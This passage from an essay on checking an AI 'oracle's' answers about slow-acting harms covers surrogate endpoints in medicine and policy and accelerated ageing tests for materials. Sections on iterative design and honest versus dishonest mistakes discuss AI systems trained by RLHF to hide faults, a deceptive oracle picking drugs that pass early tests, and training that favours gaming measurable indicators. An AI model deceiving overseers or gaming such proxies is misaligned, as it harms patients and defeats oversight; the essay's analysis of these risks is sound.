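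Asking several AIs would help if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

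Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing several mediocre models with several excellent ones would therefore reduce the number of mistakes but could make the remaining mistakes more alike.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Exam writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, and people fall for the same ones too. It is also uncertain how far multiple-choice results apply to drug design. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a second oracle's approval as independent evidence. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

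One advantage of a common cause is that regulators can count cases from different drugs together. For example, 20 drugs might share a hidden fault, each with 5,000 new users a year and a 1 in 1,000 risk of illness after ten years. Each drug would cause five cases a year from year ten, so regulators studying each drug separately would see its twentieth case in year 14. If they knew that the same oracle had proposed all 20 drugs and pooled the cases, they would see twenty by year 10.2. Withdrawing all the drugs then, rather than in year 14, would spare 380 people the illness. This requires a record of which oracle proposed each drug, and someone who thinks to look across all of them.

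### Learning from failures

People usually cope with imperfect inventions by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and improving the design. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that the greatest dangers from AI arise where this process breaks down. He was writing about AI that could kill everyone, but several of his reasons also apply to an oracle's answers.

One way harm builds up is that people may reward AIs for hiding problems. If a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they may remove the messages without fixing the errors. Wentworth thinks RLHF does the same thing, since training removes only the faults people notice. The results of Wen and colleagues two years later fit this prediction well.

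People may also not know what to ask. In Wentworth's example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised. Nobody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, though the AI would have said yes. Drug trials have a similar weakness, because researchers record the outcomes they thought of in advance. Nobody testing DES in 1950 would have planned to examine the participants' daughters for cancer twenty years later.

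Finally, the evidence may take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and Wentworth argues that only a very large test lasting decades could have revealed the damage it did to people. In effect, the public's exposure to leaded petrol served as that test. The example is weaker than it looks, because people had long known that lead was poisonous. As with DES and miscarriage, part of the failure was that people did not act on what they knew.

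Critics have objected to an argument that treats trial and error as either working or failing. They say a method such as RLHF corrects some faults and hides others, so it could still improve matters overall. Defenders of the argument reply that companies already fix the faults their customers can see, so mainly hidden ones remain. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response, asks whether people could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction fully. Its author still thinks trying this with a superintelligent system would be reckless.

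The critics seem to have the better argument about most of an oracle's answers. Doctors learned from DES and rofecoxib, and engineers learned from RAAC. They learned slowly, and many people suffered as a result, but society survived and could apply the lessons. Wentworth's argument is much stronger for an answer that could do irreversible damage to everyone before the first warning sign.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a more gradual failure. Trial and error is very good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning will make it better still, but it is much worse at achieving other goals. Over time, Christiano argues, the measurable goals will increasingly shape society. The police, for example, might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because for a while they really will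 be getting richer and most of the figures will look good.

Christiano has in mind AI systems that run much of the economy. An oracle only answers questions, but the people who choose among its answers could produce the same effect. If a health service adopts whichever treatments show the best results after a year, and developers train the next oracle on those choices, the treatments will produce better and better one-year results, whether or not patients are healthier after twenty years.

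Customers leave bad companies, voters remove bad governments, and courts punish the worst behaviour, but these corrections depend on people noticing that something is wrong, so they work best when results come quickly. Even if organisations that lose touch with reality eventually fail, a company whose product harms people after twenty years could profit from it for most of that time, and competitors who took longer to test their products might go out of business first.

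### Honest and dishonest mistakes

When an oracle's drug turns out to be harmful in year nine, people will want to know whether the oracle meant to deceive them, but they can't learn this from the failure alone. A dishonest oracle that wanted its bad drugs accepted would choose ones that pass the early tests. An honest oracle would make mistakes of every kind, but the early tests would remove the drugs that fail early. In both cases, most of the bad drugs that reach patients would be ones that fail late.

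The number of rejected answers might hint at whether an oracle is honest. In the example with 1,000 drugs, the honest oracle proposed 900 drugs that failed early and 80 that failed late, and a deceptive one might have proposed far fewer early failures. But an honest oracle would also propose few early failures if its developers had trained it on the early tests.

Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable alternative. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at detecting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained another model to produce, but it did no better than chance on the misleading answers that arose from ordinary RLHF. Those answers were also hard to classify as honest or dishonest, because training had made the model better at misleading people even though nobody had told it to. Christiano similarly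 sees no clear line between an AI whose measurable goal no longer tracks what people want and one that has stopped pursuing that goal.

Doctors can stop using the drugs that depend on the oracle's wrong answer about one protein and keep the rest, if that answer was an honest mistake. If the oracle was deceiving them, they have reason to suspect every answer that is still unverified, and stopping all the drugs based on those answers would also take away the ones that work.

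## Early indicators in medicine and public policy

An early indicator is something researchers can measure soon and use in place of a later outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival in cancer research. Using one could shorten the wait for the ten-year drug by several years. Waiting for 840 events takes up 5.6 of the imagined trial's ten years. If regulators accepted a blood marker measured after a year of treatment, the wait would be 4.4 years plus the time needed to enrol patients: 2.4 years of preparation, one year of treatment, and one year of analysis and approval.

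Researchers can predict a drug's long-term effect by combining how far it moves a marker in a short trial with how that marker relates to the outcome in records of earlier patients. If the drug raises the marker by 10 units, and in the records each extra unit goes with half a month of extra life, the predicted gain is 5 months.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which this kind of prediction is valid. Once the indicator is known, the treatment must tell nothing more about the outcome. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the indicator and *Y* the outcome, then:

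P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) write the same condition as *W* ⫫ *Y* | *S*, *X*. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and *X* stands for facts known before treatment, such as the patient's age.

A strong correlation between the indicator and the outcome isn't enough. Suppose the drug also damages the liver, which costs the average patient 8 months of life and leaves the marker unchanged. Then:

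true effect = (0.5 × 10) − 8 = −3 months

The drug shortens life, although the marker predicts that it will lengthen it. Of two patients of the same age with a marker reading of 60, the one who took the drug can expect to live 8 months less than the one who didn't. This violates Prentice's condition, because knowing who took the drug helps predict survival even when the marker reading is known. The old records can't show the harm because nobody in them took this drug.

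The condition can fail even when the drug's whole effect passes through the indicator. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) deals with hidden factors that influence both the indicator and the outcome. For example, fit people might have high marker readings and also live longer for other reasons. If the marker itself accounts for only 0.2 months of the half month per unit, and fitness accounts for the other 0.3, raising the marker by 10 units adds 2 months of life instead of 5.

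Hidden factors can even cause a change that improves an early indicator to worsen the long-term outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change to a subscription service that greatly increases use among loyal customers and slightly reduces it among those close to cancelling. The change raises average use but may also increase the number of customers who cancel.

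Researchers can test Prentice's condition only if they know the treatment, the indicator and the outcome for the same people, so someone has to wait for the outcome at least once. They can then use the indicator for other drugs, but they are assuming that a new drug will behave like the old ones.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. These patients are at higher risk of sudden death, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine, three drugs that suppressed the beats.

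According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient. Only patients whose indicator improved on treatment went on to the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

The researchers stopped encainide and flecainide in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count after an average of ten months: 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

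| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs more than doubled deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. The researchers could not explain why. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for milder side effects would have had no warning.

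Moricizine stayed in the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers changed the entry rules for this second phase to find patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias, who presumably had more to gain. They also stopped this phase early, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

Researchers measured the effect of encainide and flecainide on deaths within two years, so relying on the indicator would have saved less than two years of waiting. The difference in deaths was so large that, by the event formula, a trial needs only about 40 deaths to detect it. If a drug had done similar damage only after a decade, researchers in a trial of the same length would have concluded that it worked.

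### Accelerated approval

Regulators still rely on early indicators, partly because patients with a deadly disease may not have time to wait. The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious conditions and meet an unmet need. As *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* explains, a company can sell such a drug once trials show an effect on an indicator that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial.

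Ian Liu and colleagues studied whether cancer drugs given accelerated approval later showed clinical benefit, and published their results in *JAMA* in 2024. The American Association for Cancer Research's summary, *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), covers 46 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43 per cent) had shown longer survival or better quality of life in confirmatory trials. Another 19 had not, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024), and 7 still had no result.

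By then the FDA had given 29 of the 46 drugs full approval, so at least nine had full approval without having shown either benefit. Ten had been withdrawn for the use in question, and seven were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years. Over the period, the time from accelerated to full approval rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years, while the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years.

Full approval often means that one early indicator has confirmed another, which is not a verdict in the sense used here. Liu and colleagues also looked at all 48 conversions to full approval among drugs that entered the pathway between 2013 and 2023. The FDA based 19 on overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies), and seven on how many patients' tumours shrank, in most cases together with how long the effect lasted. It granted the remaining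 one despite a negative trial.

About half of the 39 drugs with results had shown a benefit. The true share could be higher, because a small or short trial can miss a real improvement, or lower, because Liu and colleagues counted statistical improvements that might be too small for patients to notice. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* is much more favourable, crediting the programme with more than 250,000 life-years gained and arguing that benefit can reasonably be defined in several ways. Both assessments could be right, since a few very good drugs could add many life-years while half of the others add none.

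*National Comprehensive Cancer Network Guideline Recommendations of Cancer Drugs With Accelerated Approval* notes that the link between early indicators and clinical outcomes varies substantially between types of cancer. An indicator that predicts survival well in one cancer may therefore predict it badly in another, even for the same drug.

The pathway's other weakness has been enforcement. Nearly half of the uses approved this way between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*. Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval, and companies must report progress about every six months. The law also simplified withdrawal, and an FDA spokesperson quoted in Medical Xpress' *Many cancer drugs still unproven 5 years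 after accelerated approval* (2024) said the agency can now withdraw these approvals "more quickly". Under draft guidance the FDA published in January 2025, a trial generally must have begun enrolling patients to count as "under way".

Requiring companies to start confirmatory trials early is sensible, because recruiting patients can be hard once they can get the drug from their own doctor. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished faster when companies had started them before accelerated approval. Part of that difference may arise because companies start sooner when they are more confident in a drug. The 46 drugs in the main part of Liu's study all entered the market before the new law, so they provide little evidence of how well the law works.

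### The surrogate index

Public policy researchers face the same problem with longer waits. When a school reduces class sizes, they must wait decades to learn what its pupils earn, but they can see the pupils' test scores within a year. Athey and colleagues developed a way to combine several early indicators into what they call a surrogate index, a single prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method uses two groups of people. In the experimental sample, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened to the early indicators, but the late outcome is still in the future. In the observational sample, they know the early indicators and the late outcome, but not who was treated. This second group might consist of people who left school thirty years ago. The calculation then has three steps:

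1. In the observational sample, estimate the average outcome for people with given indicators and background: *μ*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]. This is the surrogate index.
2. Use it to predict an outcome for each person in the experimental sample.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

For a randomised experiment, the estimated effect is therefore:

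*τ* = E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 1] − E[*μ*(*S*, *X*) | *W* = 0]

If the relationship is a straight line, the calculation takes only multiplication and addition. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older group, each extra point in mathematics goes with $100 more in yearly earnings, and each extra point in reading with $150 more. The predicted effect on earnings is (4 × $100) + (2 × $150) = $700 a year.

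The result is correct if three assumptions hold. First, no unmeasured factor can affect both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Second, the indicators together must meet Prentice's criterion. Third, people with the same indicators and background must have the same average outcome in both samples, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Earlier researchers also relied on comparability but rarely stated it.

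Using several indicators makes it more plausible that Prentice's criterion holds. If an education programme improves mathematics, language and social skills, a mathematics test will miss two of the three ways the programme could raise earnings. But a programme may always affect earnings in some other way. Smaller classes, for example, could help children in ways that no test in the study measures.

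Athey and colleagues prove that the two samples alone can never show these assumptions to be false, so researchers need further data on the late outcome to check them. They also show that if there is no limit on how far Prentice's criterion may fail, and the outcome can take any value, the data can't rule out an effect of any size, positive or negative.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on an experiment whose long-term results were already known. In the late 1980s, California randomly assigned welfare recipients to Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a programme to help them find work. Researchers then followed them for nine years. In Riverside, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 were not, GAIN raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

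Athey and colleagues hid the late results for Riverside and tried to predict them. For the observational sample, they used 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored which of them had been in the programme. They then compared the index with a simpler estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last:

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
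|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before the end of the follow-up. The simpler estimate was nearly twice the true effect. Riverside had urged people to take any job they could find, so employment rose quickly and the gain later shrank. The index accounted for this because the data from the other places showed how much early employment carries over into later years.

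*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a report on how companies use these methods, describes a compromise called an "autosurrogate", which multiplies the early effect by a conversion factor. In Riverside, the right factor after six quarters would have been about 0.55, but nobody could have known that at the time.

The same uncertainty affects the index. After one quarter its estimate was 1.1 points, and only the nine-year results show that six quarters were enough and one was not. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that researchers studying a new training programme could use the six-quarter version without having to choose the number of quarters themselves. GAIN is also a fairly easy case, because early employment is an obvious indicator of later employment.

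Restoring the hidden results also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions. After six quarters, Prentice's criterion held up well, since being in the programme made almost no further difference among people with the same early record. Comparability failed, because the later employment rate in Riverside was about 1 percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with the same record, too large a gap to attribute to chance. The estimate was still good, probably because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally disappears when one average is subtracted from the other.

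Most of the precision in Athey and colleagues' estimate came from their assumptions. If they had not assumed Prentice's criterion, the six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect between a loss of 18.6 points and a gain of 12.4. Without the comparability assumption, the range would have run from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4.

Technology companies have tried the index on a larger scale. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) applied it to experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more, shorter tests outweighed the loss of reliability. That conclusion suits a company that can undo a bad website change the next day, but it is much less reassuring when a drug can do permanent damage.

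### Moving to Opportunity

The housing policy in the running example resembles a real experiment called Moving to Opportunity. Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enrolled 4,604 poor families with children who lived in public or subsidised housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. HUD randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group received vouchers towards private rent but, for the first year, could use them only in areas where fewer than 10 per cent of people were poor. The second received ordinary vouchers without that limit, and the third, a control group, received no vouchers.

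About 48 per cent of families offered the restricted voucher used it. HUD's *The Moving to Opportunity for Fair Housing Demonstration Program Final Impacts Evaluation* reports that four to seven years after the families joined, adults in the restricted-voucher group felt safer and had better mental health, but they did not earn more, and their children did no better on standardised tests. After 10 to 15 years, adults had lower rates of extreme obesity and diabetes, but the evaluation still found no effect on their earnings or on those of the children who had grown up by then.

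Many people concluded that neighbourhoods mattered little for economic success. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) followed the same families through tax records up to 2012, when more of the younger children had reached their mid-twenties. Children who were under 13 when their families were offered a restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more than those in the control group. Only about half of the families had used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved was larger, at $3,477 a year, or 31 per cent of the control group's average. The offer also raised college attendance between the ages of 18 and 20 from 16.5 to 19 per cent.

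For children aged 13 to 18 at the start, the estimated loss was $967 a year, though this could have been due to chance. Moving may disrupt a teenager's friendships and schooling, and a teenager has fewer years of childhood left in which to benefit from the new area.

Chetty and colleagues identify three reasons why earlier researchers had missed the gain:

- They combined younger and older children. Even with the later data, doing this shrinks the estimate to about $300, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.
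- Too few of the younger children had grown up. In 2008 there were only 552 earnings records for them at age 24 or over. The estimate from those records was a gain of $1,841, but its margin of error was too wide to support a conclusion.
- They measured earnings between the ages of 16 and 21, when many people are still studying. At those ages, the estimated effect for younger children is a loss of $31.

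Chetty and colleagues had predicted this pattern from a separate study of more than five million families, which makes it less likely that they found it by luck while searching through many subgroups. Luck was a concern because earlier researchers had already divided these families by sex, race and city. Chetty and colleagues also estimated that, if the voucher had no effect on any child in the younger group, results this strong would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Families who used the ordinary vouchers saw about half as large a fall in neighbourhood poverty, and their younger children gained about half as much, which further supports the finding.

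Test scores missed a benefit here, whereas the indicator in CAST missed a harm. A government that had judged the policy by test scores would have predicted no gain in earnings and might have ended it. In Prentice's terms, the move must have raised earnings by some route that test scores did not capture. College attendance would probably have been a better indicator, although researchers could hardly have known that in 1994. For a child who moved at eight, it could be observed after 10 to 12 years, about five years before earnings in the mid-twenties.

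Even the 2016 result is partly a prediction. Chetty and colleagues estimate that moving a child at age eight raises lifetime earnings by about $302,000, or $99,000 in present value, but they had observed only the first few years of the children's careers, so the estimate depends on the gains lasting.

### When an oracle chooses the treatment

The evidence that an early indicator works comes from treatments people have already tried, and it may not hold for a quite different treatment proposed by an AI. Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. A new advertisement designed only to attract clicks will get them without producing sales. Similarly, a drug that works by a new mechanism could raise a blood marker without slowing the disease, or while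 causing harm that no earlier drug did.

To be comparable, past data must also include the indicator values that the new treatment produces. Suppose earlier drugs raised the marker by 2 to 10 units, and the oracle's drug raises it by 30. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would predict 15 extra months of life, but no patient in the records had a rise anywhere near that large. Past data may therefore give the least support to predictions based on the most impressive early results.

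A further problem arises if developers train the oracle to raise the marker. Take 100 past drugs, each of which raised it by 10 units. Suppose 90 did so by slowing the disease and added 6 months of life, while the other 10 acted on the marker directly and cost 4 months. The average gain is 5 months, so the marker's prediction is right on average. If training makes drugs of the harmful kind more common, the prediction stays at 5 months while the truth changes:

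| Share of drugs that act only on the marker | Predicted gain (months) | Average true gain (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| 60% | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | 5 | −3 |

Training can favour drugs that raise the marker without improving survival, just as it favoured faulty programs that passed the easy tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Picking the highest scorers from the old drugs would not cause this problem, provided the marker predicted survival equally well at high readings.

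Better indicators can reduce the problem. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers a company should target to raise its revenue over 18 months. Choosing them to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing practice, while a surrogate index closely matched the real long-term effect. But the company was choosing among known customers, so it had far less freedom to exploit a flaw in the index than an oracle designing molecules would.

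Developers could also keep some indicators out of training. If the oracle's drugs raise the marker used in training but have no effect on a held-out marker of the same disease, they are probably acting on the first marker alone. This check would cost little, since both markers could be measured in the same blood sample. It would not have helped with encainide and flecainide, whose non-fatal side effects gave no sign of the deaths that followed.

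People could also ask the oracle to propose new indicators. Many old trials stored blood samples and recorded who later died, so researchers could test a proposed marker within months against outcomes that took ten years to arrive. This test would be valid only if the oracle had not learned from those records. Researchers would still have to decide whether to trust the marker for a drug unlike any in the old trials.

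## Accelerated ageing tests for materials

Sixty years is too long to wait to learn whether the oracle's building material lasts, so engineers would try to wear it out sooner. In an accelerated ageing test, they expose samples to more heat, load, moisture or use than the material will face in service, record how long the samples last, and use the results to calculate how long the material would last in normal conditions. Manufacturers have used such tests for decades. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years.

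### Ways to speed up wear

The simplest method is to use a product more often. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 16 loads a day, it wears out in about ten months. This works only if each load does the same damage as it would in normal use. A toaster that never cools down between slices could fail from a build-up of heat that would never occur in a kitchen.

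A roof beam is in constant use, so engineers have to make each day of the test more damaging. Heat speeds up chemical reactions, such as the decay of a glue, and moisture speeds up corrosion. Extra load can damage a sample faster. It also breaks the sample at an earlier stage of decay, because a sample fails once its strength drops below the load.

Engineers often assume that a material's life is inversely proportional to a power of the load or voltage applied to it. One electrical insulation was meant for 120 volts per millimetre. If the power is 9, a test at 170 volts per millimetre ages it (170/120)⁹ ≈ 23 times as fast as normal use. If the power is 7, the factor is about 11, and if the power is 11, it is about 46. None of the 15 samples tested at 170 volts per millimetre failed in nine months, so the engineers had to estimate the power from failures at higher voltages.

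### The Arrhenius calculation

For heat, the usual formula comes from the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who found in the late 1800s that the rate of a simple chemical reaction depends on temperature as follows:

*R*(*T*) = *γ* exp(−*E*ₐ/*kT*)

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin, *γ* is a constant for the material, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1/11,605 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. *E*ₐ is the activation energy, roughly the energy molecules need to react. The higher it is, the more a rise in temperature speeds up the reaction.

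Suppose the material fails once the reaction has done a fixed amount of damage. Its lifetime is then inversely proportional to the rate, and dividing the rate in the test by the rate in normal use gives the acceleration factor:

AF = *R*(*T*_test)/*R*(*T*_use) = exp[11,605 × *E*ₐ × (1/*T*_use − 1/*T*_test)]

The constant *γ* cancels out, so engineers need only the two temperatures and the activation energy. For a material tested at 85 °C (358.15 K) and used at 25 °C (298.15 K), the difference between the reciprocals of the two kelvin temperatures is 0.000562, and multiplying by 11,605 gives 6.52. With an activation energy of 0.8 eV, the acceleration factor is exp(0.8 × 6.52) ≈ 184. A hundred days in the oven correspond to 18,400 days of use, or about 50 years.

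| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 100 days at 85 °C stand for | Test needed to represent 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 50 | 14 years | 438 days |
| 0.7 eV | 96 | 26 years | 228 days |
| 0.8 eV | 184 | 50 years | 119 days |

Engineers who assumed an activation energy of 0.8 eV would test a material that must last 60 years for 119 days and approve it if it survived. If the true value were 0.6 eV, they would have shown only that it lasts 16 years.

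Researchers can estimate the activation energy by running a second test at a lower temperature. If samples fail after 100 days at 85 °C, they should fail at 65 °C after 463 days if the activation energy is 0.8 eV, and after 316 days if it is 0.6 eV. Underestimating the lifetime at 65 °C by about a third can therefore reduce the forecast for 25 °C from 50 years to 14. Testing more samples would make the estimate more precise, but the second test would still take ten to fifteen months.

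Escobar and Meeker describe a glued electronic part whose activation energy, judging from past experience, was between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. So for a test at 120 °C and normal use at 50 °C, the acceleration factor could be anywhere from 12.9 to 46.4.

The calculations can also easily produce implausibly large factors. Peck's relationship, a common rule for humidity, multiplies the rate of damage by a power of the relative humidity. If that power were 3, raising the humidity from 40 to 85 per cent would speed up the damage about 9.6 times. Combined with the factor of 184 for heat, 100 days of testing would represent more than 480 years. The reliability engineer R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, thought factors of about 10 reasonable. He said much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic".

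### When another process does the damage

The calculation assumes that the same process damages the material in the test and in normal use, much as an early indicator in medicine has to capture how a drug affects survival. But harsh conditions can cause failures that would never happen in normal use. In one test of insulation for electromagnets, the samples at the highest voltage failed in a new way, probably because they overheated, and the analysts had to exclude them. In a test of light-emitting diodes, engineers at first included such results and calculated physically impossible lifetimes.

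Failures that appear only in the test can waste money or lead people to reject a good material. Missing a failure that will happen in service is more dangerous. Suppose two reactions attack the oracle's material. The first has an activation energy of 0.8 eV and would destroy the material in 100 days at 85 °C, or 50 years at 25 °C. The second would need 600 days at 85 °C, so in a 100-day test it does only a sixth of the damage needed for failure, and engineers may not notice it. But if its activation energy is 0.4 eV, cooling slows it much less than the first, and it destroys the material in 22 years at 25 °C.

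Engineers can look for a second process by testing at several temperatures and checking whether the results fit a single activation energy. Escobar and Meeker warn that test data can usually reveal only the most serious errors in the model, and typically provide no useful information about conditions close to normal use. Knowing the material's chemistry is a better safeguard, but people would know least about it for a truly new material.

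### The Larson-Miller parameter

Hot metal under a constant load slowly stretches, a process called creep, and eventually breaks. Steam pipes in power stations have to resist creep for decades. Engineers commonly extrapolate from short creep tests using a rule that F. R. Larson and James Miller published in 1952.

The rule follows from the Arrhenius formula. At a given load, the logarithm of the time to rupture, *t*, falls in a straight line as the temperature rises, provided temperature is plotted as 1/*T*:

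log₁₀ *t* = *A*/*T* − *C*

Rearranging gives *T*(*C* + log₁₀ *t*) = *A*, where *A* is the Larson-Miller parameter. *A* depends on the load, while *C* is a constant for the material, usually about 20 when *t* is in hours. Two tests at the same load should therefore give the same *A*, even if one is hotter and shorter than the other.

Suppose a pipe has to last 100,000 hours (11.4 years) at 600 °C, which is 873.15 K. With *C* = 20, the Larson–Miller parameter is 873.15 × (20 + 5) = 21,829. At 650 °C (923.15 K), the same value gives log₁₀ *t* = 21,829/923.15 − 20 = 3.65, so *t* is about 4,400 hours. If the rule holds, about six months of testing at 650 °C can replace more than eleven years at 600 °C.

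Like the activation energy, *C* has a large effect on the predicted life. *Temperature dependence of creep rupture life of long-term serviced Grade 91 steel* (Yaguchi, Kanai and Tamura, 2025) converts a life of 10,000 hours at 650 °C to the equivalent life at 600 °C. The result is 60,000 hours with *C* = 10, 240,000 with *C* = 20 and 890,000 with *C* = 30.

### Grade 91 steel

Grade 91, a steel with about 9 per cent chromium and 1 per cent molybdenum, was developed in the late 1970s. It let designers make boiler parts up to 40 per cent thinner than traditional steels allowed for the same creep life, according to Moreno, in *HRSG DESIGN*, and power companies adopted it widely. From the 2000s, pipes of this and similar steels began to fail unexpectedly. Yaguchi and colleagues report steam leaks at the welds of Grade 91 pipes after about 65,000 hours, or seven and a half years. Pipes of a related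 steel, Grade 122, leaked after about half that time. Yaguchi and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to design codes that greatly overestimated the steels' long-term strength.

The steel gets its strength from a fine internal structure and tiny particles that hold it in place. Over years of heat, that structure can soften unevenly, and less helpful particles grow, including Z-phase and Laves phase. Researchers still debate how much each change contributes. Short tests use high loads, which break the samples before these slow changes have gone far.

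In *Creep data sheet for 9Cr-1Mo-V-Nb steel tubes, plates and pipe*, Kimura, Taniuchi and colleagues (2025) analysed tests on 11 batches of the steel, some of which had run for close to 100,000 hours. They divided the results at half the steel's yield stress (the yield stress is roughly where permanent deformation begins). The best value of *C* was about 31 above that level and about 20 below it. A test of 10,000 hours at 650 °C would represent about a million hours at 600 °C with the first value, but about 250,000 with the second. Pipes in service are lightly loaded, so engineers who relied on high-load tests would have overestimated how long they last.

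When Kimura and colleagues analysed all the data together, they estimated that the steel could carry 83 to 87 megapascals (MPa) for 100,000 hours at 600 °C. Analysing the low loads separately reduced the estimate to 78 MPa, a cut of 6 to 10 per cent. Small changes in load greatly change how long the steel lasts. By their low-load formula, steel under 87 MPa would break after about 60,000 hours instead of 100,000.

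Official limits came down in stages as longer tests finished. Japanese organisations have reviewed the data about every five years since 2005. In 2024, Kimura and Yaguchi reported in *Revision of Long-Term Creep Strength Evaluation of Base Metal* that they had again lowered the values for pipe, which dated from 2015. In the United States, the 2021 code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) reduced the stress that designers may use, some four decades after the steel was developed. At 1,100 °F (593 °C), the cut was 15.5 per cent for the ordinary version of the steel and 11.6 per cent for a version with stricter limits on its composition.

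Extrapolation may not explain the whole American cut. Moreno thinks the main reason was that some producers met only the minimum requirements for composition and heat treatment, which left their steel weaker than the original. Becht's *Grade 91 Steel*, from an engineering consultancy, disputes this, arguing that newer steel is no worse than older and that estimates fall as analysts remove the short tests from the data. Kimura and colleagues got results that support Becht's account of the extrapolation, but they also found that some batches lasted about ten times as long as others, so manufacture matters too.

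A safety margin offset much of the error. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) explains that ASME's rules limit the design stress to at most 67 per cent of the average stress that would break the steel at 100,000 hours. Even if that average were wrongly set at 87 MPa, the limit would be 58 MPa, well below the corrected strength of 78 MPa. The leaks occurred at welds, where heat from welding had weakened the neighbouring steel. Becht also expects the margin to cover the error at 100,000 hours but warns that the estimates become less reliable for longer service lives.

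Short tests can mislead an AI that designs materials. *Effects of Chemical Composition and Heat Treatment on Creep Properties* describes tests of Grade 91 steel at 650 °C that lasted up to about 50,000 hours, nearly six years. Extra aluminium weakened the steel in both short and long tests, but a high chromium content weakened it only in the long ones. An AI trained on the short tests would learn to avoid aluminium but not to limit chromium.

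### An extrapolation that held

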